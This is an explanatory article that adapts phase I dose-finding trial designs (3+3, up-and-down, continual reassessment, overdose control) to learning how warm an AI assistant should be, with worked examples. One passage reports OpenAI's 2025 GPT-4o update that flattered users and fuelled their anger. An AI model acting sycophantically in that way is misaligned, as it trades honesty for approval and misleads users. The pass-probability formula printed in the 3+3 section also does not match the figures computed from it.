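# Dose-finding trials as a model for AI systems that learn how much people want

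## What is a dose-finding trial, and how is it like learning how much someone wants?

A dose-finding trial is an experiment to work out how much of a drug to give. It is part of phase I, the first stage of testing in people, and its result sets the dose for the larger trials that follow. Nobody knows beforehand how much people can tolerate. Investigators can only find out by giving them the drug, and too much may injure them.

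Some AI systems pose a similar problem. A conversational assistant can be cool or warm, an app can send a prompt once a day or every hour, and a device can deliver a faint stimulus or a strong one. Designers have to try different amounts on users to learn which suits them, and some amounts will be unpleasant or worse. The *intensity level* is how much of something a person gets, including a drug dose, and the experimenter varies it along an ordered scale. No AI developer appears to have tuned a system with a clinical escalation design so far, so applying these designs to AI is an inference from medicine, although one research group has already borrowed the idea of a dose.

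### How a first trial runs

Most of the methods come from cancer medicine, particularly cytotoxic chemotherapy, which damages both tumours and healthy tissue. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the classic procedure in *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024). Investigators increased the dose in steps, treating a few patients at a time for short periods, until severe or life-threatening side effects reached a rate fixed in advance.

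Cancer researchers test doses one after another, using each result to choose the next dose, instead of running the simpler experiment of randomly assigning patients to all the doses at once. Aziz, Kaufmann and Riviere (2019) explain in *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Trials* that the simpler experiment would expose patients on the highest doses to very high toxicity and give those on the lowest a useless dose, and that there are few patients to begin with. O'Quigley and Zohar (2006), in *Experimental designs for phase I and phase I/II dose-finding studies*, say investigators should aim to overdose few patients, underdose few patients, need few patients in total, and recover quickly when their first guesses are wrong. These aims conflict, since raising the dose very cautiously leaves more patients on doses too weak to help them.

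Investigators base their first guess at a dose on animal studies. Under the FDA's *S9 Nonclinical Evaluation for Anticancer Pharmaceuticals* (2010), the starting dose should be reasonably safe and still likely to have some effect on the body. For many drugs, a common choice is one tenth of the dose that is severely toxic to 10% of rodents. If severe toxicity rose steeply with dose in the animals, investigators should consider increasing the dose in smaller steps than the usual doubling.

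Investigators can use animal data to choose a starting dose, but the data reveal little about how high the doses will eventually go. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (Burnett, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of rViscumin, a drug for solid tumours, that began at 10 nanograms per kilogram. The investigators had specified doses up to 800, with permission to go higher if nothing bad happened, and they ended at 5,600. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* (Li, Zhou and Yan, 2024) reviewed 256 phase I cancer trials published from 2020 to 2022. Almost all began at the lowest dose. In about 48% of the escalation trials, the investigators never reached the limit they were looking for, and in 2.3% the limit was below the lowest dose.

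Patients enter in *cohorts*, small groups who all get the same level before the investigators make their next decision. Moving the next cohort up one level is *escalation*, and moving it down one level is *de-escalation*. *BE-BOIN* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that three is the most common cohort size and gives a rule of thumb of six patients per level, or 30 for a trial with five levels. The investigators usually watch each cohort for side effects through the first treatment cycle, which often lasts 21 or 28 days.

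A small trial in advanced stomach cancer, also described by Burnett and colleagues, shows how this works. Every patient received a fixed dose of one drug, docetaxel, along with a second drug, 5-fluorouracil, which started at 250 mg per square metre of body surface per day and rose by 250 at each step. No one had a serious side effect at 250. At 500 one patient did, so the investigators treated three more at the same dose, and none of those three had a serious side effect. At 750 two patients had serious side effects, so the investigators stopped there and recommended 500.

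### What counts as too much

Investigators count *dose-limiting toxicities*, or DLTs, which are side effects defined before the trial starts as bad enough to count against a dose. A DLT is usually an event of grade 3 or higher on a standard scale from 1 (mild) to 5 (death), but each protocol has its own definition, as Brock, Homer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Is more better?*. In the stomach cancer trial, a DLT was fever with a low white-cell count, or any other toxicity of grade 3 or 4 except hair loss. The rViscumin investigators left out nausea, vomiting and any fever they could quickly control.

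What the investigators count as a DLT can change which dose they choose. The first DLT in the rViscumin trial came in the eleventh patient, at 4,000 nanograms per kilogram, and the investigators later reclassified it as something milder. If they had kept the original classification, they would have chosen a lower dose.

Next they need a *target rate*, the share of people with a DLT that they will accept at the chosen level. For cytotoxic drugs the target is above zero, because a dose that harms nobody probably does nothing to the tumour either. O'Quigley and Zohar describe how researchers came to treat toxicity as a stand-in for benefit. Targets usually fall between 20% and 33%, and *Improving Maximum Tolerated Dose Selection in Model‐Assisted Designs for Phase I Trials* gives about 30% as the convention.

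The *maximum tolerated dose*, or MTD, is the dose whose DLT rate is closest to the target rate. If there are $K$ levels, $p_k$ is the unknown probability of a DLT at level $k$, and $\theta$ is the target rate, then the MTD is the level

$$k^* = \underset{k \in \{1,\dots,K\}}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; |\theta - p_k|.$$

In the rViscumin trial, the target DLT probability was 20%. The investigators estimated a probability of 16% at 5,600 nanograms per kilogram and 31% at the next dose up, so 5,600 was closer to the target. The word "maximum" can mislead, because the closest dose may have a DLT probability slightly above the target. With a target of 30% and neighbouring doses at 18% and 32%, the formula selects the dose at 32%. Some researchers, including Brock and colleagues, define the MTD as the highest dose whose toxicity stays under a ceiling. With a ceiling of 30%, the MTD would be the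 dose at 18%.

All of this depends on *monotonicity*, the assumption that the risk of harm never falls as intensity rises. O'Quigley and Zohar state it first for a single patient. Someone who has a DLT at one dose would also have had it at every higher dose, and someone who tolerates a dose would have tolerated every lower one. Each patient therefore has a threshold, which the investigators never observe directly. In a group of three patients with different thresholds, the DLT rate rises by one third at each threshold. With thousands of patients, the steps blur into a smooth rising curve, and the investigators look for the dose at which the curve reaches the target rate.

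The designs need only the group version of the assumption, which lets researchers use results at one dose to judge higher doses that nobody has tried. Two DLTs at level 3, for example, also count against levels 4 and 5. The assumption holds up fairly well for drug toxicity. Brock and colleagues examined results from 115 papers on cancer dose-finding and found good support for it across most kinds of treatment. It often fails when a trial combines two drugs, as Ji (2026) notes in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*.

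### From patients to users

Each part of the trial has a counterpart in learning a preference.

| In a drug trial | In learning how much people want |
|---|---|
| Dose | Intensity level, such as the warmth of an assistant |
| Patient | User |
| Dose-limiting toxicity | Overshoot event: a response, defined in advance, showing that a level was too much |
| Target rate of DLTs | Target rate of overshoot events |
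| Maximum tolerated dose | The level whose overshoot rate is closest to the target |
| Cohort of patients | Small group of users who all get the same level |
| First treatment cycle | The period in which a user's response counts |

The first row has a precedent in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built five versions of a language model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, by adding a fixed pattern called a steering vector to the model's internal activity at different strengths. A single number set the strength, and a check with 297 people confirmed that the behaviour strengthened in a straight line as the number rose. The researchers call the method "analogous to dose-response curves in pharmacology and toxicology". They randomly assigned 2,028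 British adults to the five versions at the same time, whereas cancer researchers avoid that design and escalate the dose instead.

Users can also turn ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm up or down, as OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* explains.

Current practice looks weakest in the row for overshoot events. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the company first tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI did not measure sycophancy, the habit of pleasing users at the expense of honesty or good sense, before launch. It released the update over two days and began a full rollback the following Monday.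 In trial terms, OpenAI gave the new level to one small cohort without defining an overshoot event to count, then gave it to everyone. The comparison is loose, since OpenAI had combined several changes to training rather than adjusting a single dose. A dose-finding protocol would still have required someone to define "too much" before any user saw the update.

This gap opens easily for a technical reason. Software that learns from user feedback often treats the task as a *multi-armed bandit*, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options (the "arms") and observes how well it did. Recommender systems and online advertising use such algorithms. Aziz and colleagues show that dose-finding is also a bandit problem, but with a different goal. Most bandit algorithms look for the arm with the largest average reward, while a dose-finding algorithm looks for the arm closest to a threshold.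 If the reward is a count of approving clicks, a typical bandit algorithm will keep raising the warmth as long as the clicks rise, and complaints will have no effect unless somebody includes them in the calculation.

The first difference between the two problems is the goal. Investigators in a classic trial look for the highest dose people can tolerate because they assume that a stronger dose works better, whereas the amount someone likes best may be well below the most they can tolerate. The assumption that more is better is shaky even for drugs. Brock and colleagues found very little evidence that benefit keeps rising with dose. Skånland and Tjønnfjord (2022), in *Determining drug dose in the era of targeted therapies*, describe duvelisib, a leukaemia drug with a maximum tolerated dose of 75 mg twice a day. Its investigators recommended 25 mg because patients responded about as well to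 the lower dose. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues found that a moderately warm model appealed to people more than the warmest one.

### A running example

Suppose an assistant has five levels of warmth, from 1 (reserved) to 5 (effusive). An overshoot event occurs when a person reports that the warmth was too much, and the target rate of these events is 0.30. The experimenter started at level 1, using cohorts of three people, and has reached level 3. All the numbers are invented.

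| Warmth level | True overshoot rate (unknown to the experimenter) | People tried | Overshoot events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.45 | none yet | – |
| 5 | 0.60 | none yet | – |

Level 3 is the right answer because its true rate equals the target. The rates describe the group, so some people might love level 5 or hate level 2.

Two complaints from three people misleadingly suggest a rate of 67%, more than double the true rate. This kind of bad luck is common. When the true rate is 30%, about 22% of three-person cohorts will produce two or more complaints. Having no complaints is also weak evidence. If level 2 had a true rate of 30%, about 34% of three-person cohorts would still produce none.

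O'Quigley and Zohar also use the same pattern of results (none in three, none in three, two in three) in an illustration with six doses and a target of 0.20. In their example, the true rate at level 3 was 0.45, and the correct level was 2. So the same nine results can occur when level 3 is correct and when it is far too high. With any of the designs, the experimenter has to choose the next person's level from those nine results and the design's assumptions.

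## How does the 3+3 rule work, and how often does it find the right level?

The 3+3 rule is a fixed procedure for moving between doses by counting DLTs in groups of three and six people. *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* (Jaki, Clive and Weir, 2013) traces it to a 1972 clinical pharmacology course in Brussels. Three people start at the lowest level, and the experimenter then follows this table.

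| Events so far at the current level | What the experimenter does |
|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | Moves up and tries three new people |
| 1 of 3 | Tries three more people at the same level |
| 2 or 3 of 3 | Stops |
| 1 of 6 | Moves up and tries three new people |
| 2 or more of 6 | Stops |

When the trial stops at a level, the experimenter declares the level just below it to be the MTD. If the trial stops at level 1, there is no lower level to declare. If the top level passes, the experimenter declares it the MTD.

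In the running example, nobody complains at levels 1 and 2, and two of three people complain at level 3. The experimenter therefore stops after nine people and selects level 2, which is one level too low.

*Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics of various Phase I oncology designs* (Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues, 2016) describes another version of the rule, in which investigators declare a level only after six people have tried it. Here the experimenter would give level 2 to three more people and declare it if at most one of the six complained, which has about a 94% chance. Otherwise the experimenter would check level 1 in the same way, and in either case nobody would get level 3 again.

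### The chance of passing a level

Suppose each person at a level has a probability $p$ of an event, independently of the others. There are two ways to pass. All three people may be free of events, with probability $(1-p)^3$. Or exactly one of the three has an event, with probability $3p(1-p)^2$, and the next three have none, with probability $(1-p)^3$. Adding these gives

$$P_{\text{pass}}(p) = (1-p)^3 + 3p(1-p)^2(1-p)^3.$$

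At level 3, where $p = 0.30$, the probability of passing is 0.343 + 0.151 = 0.494, so the correct level fails slightly more often than it passes.

To declare level 3, the experimenter has to pass levels 1, 2 and 3 and then fail level 4. The probability of this is 0.973 × 0.814 × 0.494 × (1 − 0.234), or about 0.30. The same method gives the rest of the table.

| Warmth level | True overshoot rate | Chance of passing, if tried | Chance that the rule selects it |
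|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 97% | 18% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 81% | 40% |
| 3 (correct) | 0.30 | 49% | 30% |
| 4 | 0.45 | 23% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.60 | 8% | 1% |

The experimenter finds the right level 30% of the time, goes too low or finds nothing 61% of the time, and goes too high 9% of the time. These figures depend on the version of the rule. In the one Skånland and Tjønnfjord describe, investigators stop as soon as they see one event in six people and select that level, which lowers the chance of selecting level 3 to about 22%.

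The trial is also very small, which explains some of its inaccuracy. It would use about 13 people on average, about two of whom would get level 4 or 5, and would produce between two and three overshoot events.

The running example wasn't designed to make the rule look bad. *AplusB* (Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander, 2016) works through a four-dose trial with true DLT rates of 5%, 10%, 33% and 60%. The rule had a 50% chance of selecting the second dose, even though only 10% of patients would have a DLT on it.

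### Why the answer comes out low

If an unlucky cohort makes level 2 look dangerous, the trial ends there. A lucky cohort usually has less effect, because if it makes level 4 look safe, the experimenter moves up only to level 5 and probably stops there.

Each extra level also adds another chance to stop early. If ten levels each have a true event rate of only 10%, each level passes about 91% of the time, but the chance of passing all ten is only about 37%. In an assistant with finely graded warmth settings, adding more settings at the bottom of the scale would therefore lower the setting the rule chose, even if users' tastes stayed the same.

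The rule also has no target rate. Someone who would accept complaints from 10% of users would follow the same instructions as someone who would accept them from 40%. Wheeler and colleagues calculated that a level is equally likely to pass or fail when its true rate is 29.7%. This is below the 33% that many people assume the rule aims for, because two events in six people are enough to stop. In their examples, the average true rate at the selected dose was lower, at 19% or 20%. In the running example it is about 21%, against a target of 30%. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues put the rule's implicit target at about 20%, or 17% in the version that requires six people at the declared level.

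An experimenter can shift this implicit target by changing the cohort size and the number of events allowed. In one design that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied, the experimenter tests four people at a level and, if one or two have events, tests four more at the same level. The level passes if at most two of the eight have events. This design's implicit target is between 25% and 31%, which suits the running example better. It would select level 3 about 39% of the time, but it needs more people, and the experimenter still can't set a target of 0.30 directly.

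Finally, the rule doesn't use results from other levels, which Jaki and colleagues count among its main statistical faults. Results from three patients alone give very little information. When one of three patients has a DLT, Jaki and colleagues calculate that the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.8% to 90.6%. With one DLT in six patients, the interval still runs from 0.4% to 64%.

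In the shared data, none of the six people at levels 1 and 2 complained, which is weak evidence that the two complaints at level 3 were partly bad luck. Under the 3+3 rule, the experimenter would have made the same decision after a more worrying record of one complaint in six people at each lower level.

### Why investigators still use it

The rule is easy to explain and check. A doctor can run the trial without a statistician or a computer, and everyone can see in advance what each result will lead to. *Embracing model-based designs for dose-finding trials* (Love, Brown and colleagues, 2017) argues for replacing the rule but reports that clinicians like it because they see it as practical and familiar, with safe, conservative results. Clinicians also often informally consider results from lower doses and experience from previous trials, so they don't apply the rule as blindly as the table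 suggests.

Love and colleagues surveyed clinicians, statisticians and others about what kept them from using designs based on a statistical model, and 79 of 200 people replied. Of those, 57% cited lack of training and 53% cited lead investigators' preference for 3+3. Some had run a trial with a statistical model and found it slower or larger than a typical 3+3 trial. Love and colleagues reply that the first trial need not be smaller, because the saving comes when investigators take a more accurate dose into later, expensive trials.

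Other defenders want to improve the rule. Skånland and Tjønnfjord think clinicians are more likely to accept an improved 3+3 than a method that requires a lot of statistical expertise. The improvements they list include treating more patients and watching for side effects beyond the first treatment cycle.

Most of this defence would not apply to AI. A company that runs a conversational assistant has computers, statisticians and plenty of users, so it gains little from a rule that can be applied by hand to 13 people. The argument from caution applies better, because an assistant that is slightly too reserved probably does much less harm than a cancer dose that is too low, which may leave a tumour untreated.

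Use of the rule has fallen, but how far is unclear. Jaki and colleagues cite a count showing that 96.7% of phase I cancer trials published in 2007 and 2008 used 3+3. For 2020 to 2022, Li and colleagues found it in about 74% of dose-escalation trials, down from 88% in an earlier review. The American Association for Cancer Research's *Key Considerations for Improving Dosage Optimization in Oncology* (2025) states that most first-in-human cancer trials still use 3+3.

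MedPath's *FDA's Project Optimus Drives 27% Surge in Bayesian Trial Designs* gives a very different picture, describing an analysis of 367 phase I cancer trials from 2021 to 2024 in which the share of Bayesian designs rose from 48% to 75%. These designs update a statistical estimate as results come in. The rise followed Project Optimus, which the FDA began in 2021 to reform how companies choose cancer drug doses. Timing may explain part of the gap, because Li and colleagues counted published results, and investigators would have designed many of those trials years earlier. The two groups may also have sampled different kinds of trials. It seems safe to say that 3+3 remains very common and that companies designing new trials are moving away from it.

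### Up-and-down designs

AACR dates the 3+3 design to the 1940s, three decades before the Brussels course. That date fits a different family, the *up-and-down designs*, which researchers developed for testing explosives and studying the senses. *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs* (2012) points out that people often confuse the two.

In the original up-and-down design, the experimenter moves up one level after each person who has no event and down one level after each person who has one, until the experiment ends. The level varies, but it keeps returning to the point where moves up and down are equally likely. Oron and Flournoy (2024), in *Up-and-Down*, call this the *balance point*. At a level with event rate $p$, the chance of moving up is $1-p$ and of moving down is $p$, so the balance point is at an event rate of 50%.

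Half of people having an event is too many for most purposes. Experimenters can lower the balance point by making it harder to move up:

- **Several in a row.** The experimenter moves up only after $k$ people in a row have had no event at the current level, and moves down after any event. The balance point solves $(1-p)^k = 0.5$, which gives 29% for $k=2$ and 21% for $k=3$.
- **A biased coin.** After a person has no event, the experimenter moves up with probability $\theta/(1-\theta)$ and otherwise stays. For a target of $\theta = 0.30$ the probability is 0.43, and the balance point is exactly 30%.
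- **Groups.** With cohorts of three, the experimenter moves up after no events, stays after one and moves down after two or three. The balance point is about 35%.

The group version looks a lot like 3+3, but it lets the experimenter go back up after moving down. After two complaints at level 3, the experimenter gives level 2 to the next cohort. If nobody complains, the cohort after that gets level 3 again, so a single unlucky cohort has little lasting effect. 3+3 never allows this return, which is why Oron and Flournoy insist that it doesn't belong to the same family.

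These designs don't include rules for when to stop or how to estimate the final level. Experimenters usually fix the number of people beforehand. Oron and Flournoy recommend estimating the final level by fitting a rising curve to the event rates at all the levels, which uses every result.

### Staircases in the study of the senses

Psychologists call the same procedure a *staircase* and use it to find the faintest stimulus a person can detect, often running the whole experiment on one participant. Suppose a listener hears a tone at 40 and 35 decibels, misses it at 30, hears it again at 35 and misses it again at 30. The volume changed direction at 30, 35 and 30, and the average of these turning points, about 32 decibels, estimates the listener's threshold. If the researcher lowers the volume only after two detections in a row and raises it after any miss, the volume settles where the listener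 hears the tone about 71% of the time.

A researcher could look for a comfortable loudness in the same way, by asking a listener whether each sound is too loud. With the original rule, the volume would settle where the listener complains half the time. With the version that requires two acceptable sounds in a row before turning the volume up, it would settle where the listener complains about 29% of the time. This is a close precedent for learning how warm an assistant should be, because the researcher learns an intensity from yes-or-no answers, which can be about comfort instead of injury.

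A staircase repeatedly crosses the threshold, which is harmless with a faint tone but unacceptable with a toxic drug. It would suit an AI system only where overshooting is mild and brief. One person's answers to repeated questions also aren't independent. Oron and Flournoy mention that participants' responses drift as they tire, and they think researchers haven't studied the consequences thoroughly. Users might similarly get used to a warm assistant, or tire of it, during the experiment.

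### Have statisticians neglected these designs?

Up-and-down designs are standard in sensory research and explosives testing and popular in anaesthesiology, toxicology and materials science, but statisticians now publish very little about them. Most new work is on designs that re-estimate the best level after each result and assign the next person to it. Oron and Flournoy argue that these designs tend to settle early on a level that looks good, and that correcting a misleading start can take longer than the whole trial. In their own simulations, up-and-down designs did at least as well as the newer ones.

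The neglect seems real. Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus*, reviewed 722 methodological papers and found that fixed-rule designs, including 3+3 variants, made up less than 10% of the new proposals. It is harder to judge whether the neglect is a mistake, because Oron and Flournoy are committed advocates of up-and-down designs and were finishing a book on them when they wrote.

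The main objection to an up-and-down design is that it keeps sending people back to levels where others have already had events. If the group version ran for a long time in the running example, about 42% of cohorts would get level 3, but 34% would get level 4 and 9% would get level 5. Oron and Flournoy agree that this is a valid concern. Their remedy is an extra rule that bars a level once the results there look bad enough, though they acknowledge that any such rule reduces accuracy somewhat.

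## How does the continual reassessment method learn from every participant?

The continual reassessment method, or CRM, fits a rising curve to the results from every level tried so far. The next people get the level whose estimated event rate is closest to the target. O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher proposed the method for cancer trials in *Continual reassessment method* (1990). They argued that investigators in these trials want to find one dose, so the curve has to be roughly right only near that dose, and that each patient should get whichever dose looks best on the evidence so far.

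### The skeleton and the curve

Before the trial, the experimenter writes down a guess at the event rate for each level. Statisticians call this list of guesses the *skeleton*. The guesses have to rise from one level to the next, but they don't have to be accurate. A common model then shifts the whole list with a single number, $b$:

$$p_i = a_i^{\exp(b)}$$

Here $a_i$ is the guess for level $i$ and $p_i$ is the event rate under the model. When $b$ is zero, the rates equal the guesses. A negative $b$ raises every rate and a positive $b$ lowers them all, so an event at one level changes the estimates at every level.

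The method uses one adjustable number for all five levels. O'Quigley and Conaway (2010), in *Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs*, defend this choice by pointing out that the method eventually sends everyone to a single level. Results from a single level can determine only one number. With two adjustable numbers, infinitely many curves would fit those results equally well.

The experimenter starts with a *prior*, a set of weights representing how plausible each value of $b$ is. After each cohort, the experimenter raises the weights of the values that predicted the results well and lowers the rest. The experimenter then uses the new weights to average the predicted event rates at each level, and picks the level whose average is closest to the target. When the trial ends, the estimate of the MTD is the level that the next person would have received.

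### One update, worked through

In the running example, suppose the experimenter happened to guess the true rates, so the skeleton is 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60. To keep the arithmetic short, let $b$ be −0.5, 0 or 0.5, with equal weight on each. The results so far are no complaints from three people at level 1, none from three at level 2 and two from three at level 3. If $b = 0$, the chance of exactly these results is

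$$0.95^3 \times 0.85^3 \times 3(0.30)^2(0.70) \approx 0.100.$$

The same calculation for the other two values gives the table below. Each new weight is that row's chance divided by the sum of all three chances.

| Value of $b$ | Rate at level 1 | Rate at level 2 | Rate at level 3 | Chance of these results | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.068 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.100 | 0.48 |
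| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.042 | 0.20 |

The estimate at level 3 is 0.32 × 0.48 + 0.48 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.14, or about 0.33. The estimates for all five levels are 0.08, 0.18, 0.33, 0.47 and 0.61. Level 3 is closest to the target of 0.30, so the next cohort gets level 3 again. Under the 3+3 rule, the experimenter would already have stopped and chosen level 2.

Without the results from the six people who didn't complain at the lower levels, the estimates would be 0.40 at level 3 and 0.24 at level 2, and the next cohort would move down. It would also move down if one person in six had complained at each lower level. The three-value prior is crude, but a bell-shaped prior (mean 0, standard deviation 1.16) gives about 0.34 at level 3 and leads to the same decision.

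O'Quigley and Conaway report what the CRM did next in the earlier six-dose illustration, which had the same nine results but a target of 0.20. The estimated rate at level 3 was 0.32, almost the same as here, but level 2, at 0.15, was closer to the lower target. The tenth patient and everyone after that therefore got level 2. After 16 patients, the estimated rate at level 2 was 0.21, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39.

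Because the experimenter can redo the calculation at any time, cohorts don't have to be the planned size. Park, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Deviation From Planned Cohort Size and Operating Characteristics*, found that only 10 of 45 published trials had kept to their planned cohort sizes. When they simulated trials with similar deviations, the CRM's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on average. The 3+3 rule doesn't specify what to do after most such deviations. The CRM's flexibility would be useful with an app, where some users would drop out before answering.

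### Overdose control

The estimate of 0.33 at level 3 is an average that includes a 32% chance that the rate is 0.48. An experimenter who worries about this risk can add *overdose control*, which forbids any level whose estimated probability of being too toxic exceeds a set limit.

Suppose the rule bars any level with more than a 25% chance of a rate above 0.35. At level 3, only $b = -0.5$ gives a rate that high, and it has 32% of the weight, so the rule bars level 3. At level 2, the highest of the three rates is 0.32, so the next cohort gets level 2. The true rate at level 3 is 0.30, so this caution was unnecessary, but the experimenter can't know that after nine people.

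Investigators testing ceritinib, a lung cancer drug, used a rule like this. Burnett and colleagues report that each new patient got the largest dose with less than a 25% chance that the DLT risk exceeded 33%. The trial treated 19 patients and ended at 750 mg, where that chance was 7.3%.

The rule comes from *escalation with overdose control*, or EWOC, which Babb, Rogatko and Zacks introduced in 1998. Tighiouart and Rogatko (2010), in *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials*, explain the mathematics. EWOC works with the probability distribution of the MTD itself, written $\gamma$. The next dose is the value $x$ for which

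$$P(\gamma < x \mid \text{results so far}) = \alpha,$$

so the chance that the next patient gets more than the MTD is $\alpha$, often 0.25. If only fixed doses are available, investigators can round $x$ down for safety or round it to the nearest dose, as *Comparison between continuous and discrete doses using Escalation With Overdose Control* (2017) explains.

In the running example, the right level is 2 if $b = -0.5$, 3 if $b = 0$ and 4 if $b = 0.5$. Level 3 therefore has a 32% chance of being too high. This exceeds $\alpha = 0.25$, so the next cohort again gets level 2.

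The value of $\alpha$ reflects how bad an overdose is compared with an underdose. Tighiouart and Rogatko show that EWOC picks the dose with the smallest expected loss when each unit above the MTD counts $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ times as much as a unit below it. With $\alpha = 0.25$, going over is three times as bad as falling short by the same amount. The designer of an assistant could first decide how much worse too much warmth is than too little, then set $\alpha$ to match. If it were only twice as bad, $\alpha$ would be one third, and the experimenter would barely be allowed to stay at level 3.

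To keep this caution from leaving too many people on weak doses, many investigators start with a small $\alpha$ and raise it as they learn more. In a trial of the cancer drug R115777, they raised it from 0.3 to 0.5. The yes-or-no results from 33 patients were still too few to locate the MTD precisely. The next dose would have been 328 mg per square metre, but the 95% interval for the MTD ran from about 160 to 536, most of the trial's range of 60 to 600.

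### Early jumps and coherence

Without added limits, the CRM can move up very fast. In the running example, the initial estimate closest to the target is at level 3, so the original method would have started the first patient there. If the experimenter starts at level 1 instead and none of the first three people complains, the estimate at level 3 is 0.28, and the next cohort would skip level 2.

*How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019) describes a leukaemia trial with five doses from 0.5 to 6 mg per square metre per day. After three patients took the lowest dose without a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), the model selected the highest dose, twelve times as much, for the next cohort. The investigators gave 3 mg instead. They eventually chose 5 mg, at which four of twelve patients had DLTs, close to their target of 33%.

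In a trial that Oron and Hoff recount in *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs*, six patients took the third of six doses without a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), and nobody refused to skip straight to the sixth. Three of the four patients given the sixth dose had DLTs, as did five of six then given the fourth and three of six given the third when the trial returned to it. In total, 11 of the 22 patients had DLTs. When Oron and Hoff redid the calculation, they found that the model's final choice should have been the second dose, which no one had received.

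The standard remedy is to forbid skipping untried levels when raising the dose. Investigators can also start low and wait before the first increase. *Early Intravenous Beta-Blockade with Esmolol in Adults with Severe Traumatic Brain Injury*, a trial of a blood-pressure drug for brain injury, set a target of only 10% and didn't allow escalation between the first and second cohorts.

Cautious starts can create a new problem, however. Oron and Hoff describe another trial, with 15 doses, in which the investigators began at the lowest although the model recommended the tenth. After 16 patients without a DLT, they moved from the fourth dose to the seventh. The next two patients had DLTs, yet the model now recommended the ninth dose. The investigators paused the trial, changed the model and continued at the sixth dose.

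A design is *coherent* if it never escalates straight after a DLT and never de-escalates straight after a result without one. The statistician Ying Kuen Cheung proved that a CRM with one adjustable number is coherent whenever the current level is the model's choice. Coherence can fail when a low start or a ban on skipping levels has held people below that choice. The trial may then keep escalating toward the model's choice even after a couple of DLTs. Investigators can easily prevent this by adding a rule that nobody gets a higher level than the last person who had a DLT.

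Tighiouart and Rogatko prove that EWOC is coherent, but Burnett and colleagues warn that it may escalate the dose after a DLT. They probably disagree because the proof keeps $\alpha$ fixed. Raising $\alpha$ during the trial pushes the dose up, which can outweigh the effect of one DLT.

### When the skeleton is wrong

Assuming that the experimenter had guessed the true rates was generous. Suppose the guesses were far too optimistic, at 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 and 0.30, as if level 5 were the right one. With the same nine results and the same three values of $b$, the estimates are 0.21 at level 3 and 0.30 at level 4. The next cohort would move up even though two of three people had complained.

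This is partly due to the narrow prior, which keeps $b$ from going below −0.5 however bad the results are. With the smooth prior used earlier, the estimate at level 3 rises to 0.28 and the next cohort stays at that level. So a bad skeleton does much less damage when the prior lets $b$ vary enough to correct it.

A wide prior still favours some levels over others. Oron and Hoff simulated trials of 32 people with six levels, using one skeleton and three priors. When level 6 was correct, the CRM selected it in 41% of trials with a prior that encouraged escalation, but in only 7% with a prior that favoured the lower levels. When level 2 was correct, the CRM selected it in 46% of trials with the prior that encouraged escalation and 54% with the one that favoured lower levels.

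Defenders of the CRM reply that the model corrects itself near the target. With the optimistic skeleton, many results from level 1 alone would make level 4 look right, whereas many from level 3 would make level 3 look right, because the model can match the true rate at any one level exactly. As more participants are assigned to levels near the target, errors elsewhere on the curve matter less. O'Quigley and Conaway give conditions under which the method eventually settles on the MTD, though Oron and Hoff note that most of the randomly generated curves in one study failed to meet them. A weaker guarantee is that the method ends at a level whose event rate is acceptably near the target, but neither guarantee helps much in a trial of 30 people.

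The more practical reply is to calibrate the skeleton. Lee and Cheung devised a method in which the experimenter names an *indifference interval*, a range of event rates that would all be acceptable, such as 0.25 to 0.35. The skeleton is then spaced so that, whenever the model is undecided between two neighbouring levels, their rates are at the two ends of the interval. For the model used here, with target $\theta$ and half-width $\delta$, this means

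$$\frac{\ln a_{i+1}}{\ln a_i} = \frac{\ln(\theta+\delta)}{\ln(\theta-\delta)}.$$

If the experimenter guesses that level 3 is right, the skeleton is 0.12, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50. The experimenter only needs to guess one level instead of five rates. The nine results then give an estimate of 0.30 at level 3, so the next cohort stays at that level. Wheeler and colleagues advise simulating many trials with different true rates before starting, and adjusting the skeleton and prior until the results are acceptable. They warn that guesses too close together slow escalation, and those too far apart make it harder to reach the right level.

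Some evidence suggests that the choice of skeleton matters less in practice. *Continual reassessment method for dose escalation clinical trials in oncology* (James, Symeonides and colleagues, 2016) applied six ways of choosing a skeleton to data from a finished cancer trial, and all six led to the true MTD. But this is only one trial, and 3+3 found the same dose.

Another approach is to drop the skeleton. In *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees*, Lee (2026) combines EWOC with a flexible model that assumes little about the curve except that toxicity doesn't fall as the dose rises. The model uses a toxicity score instead of a yes-or-no event. In simulated trials of up to 45 patients, its two versions had the lowest average error on four of seven dose-toxicity curves. An assistant's users could likewise rate how excessive the warmth felt, which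 would give the experimenter more information per person than knowing only whether they complained.
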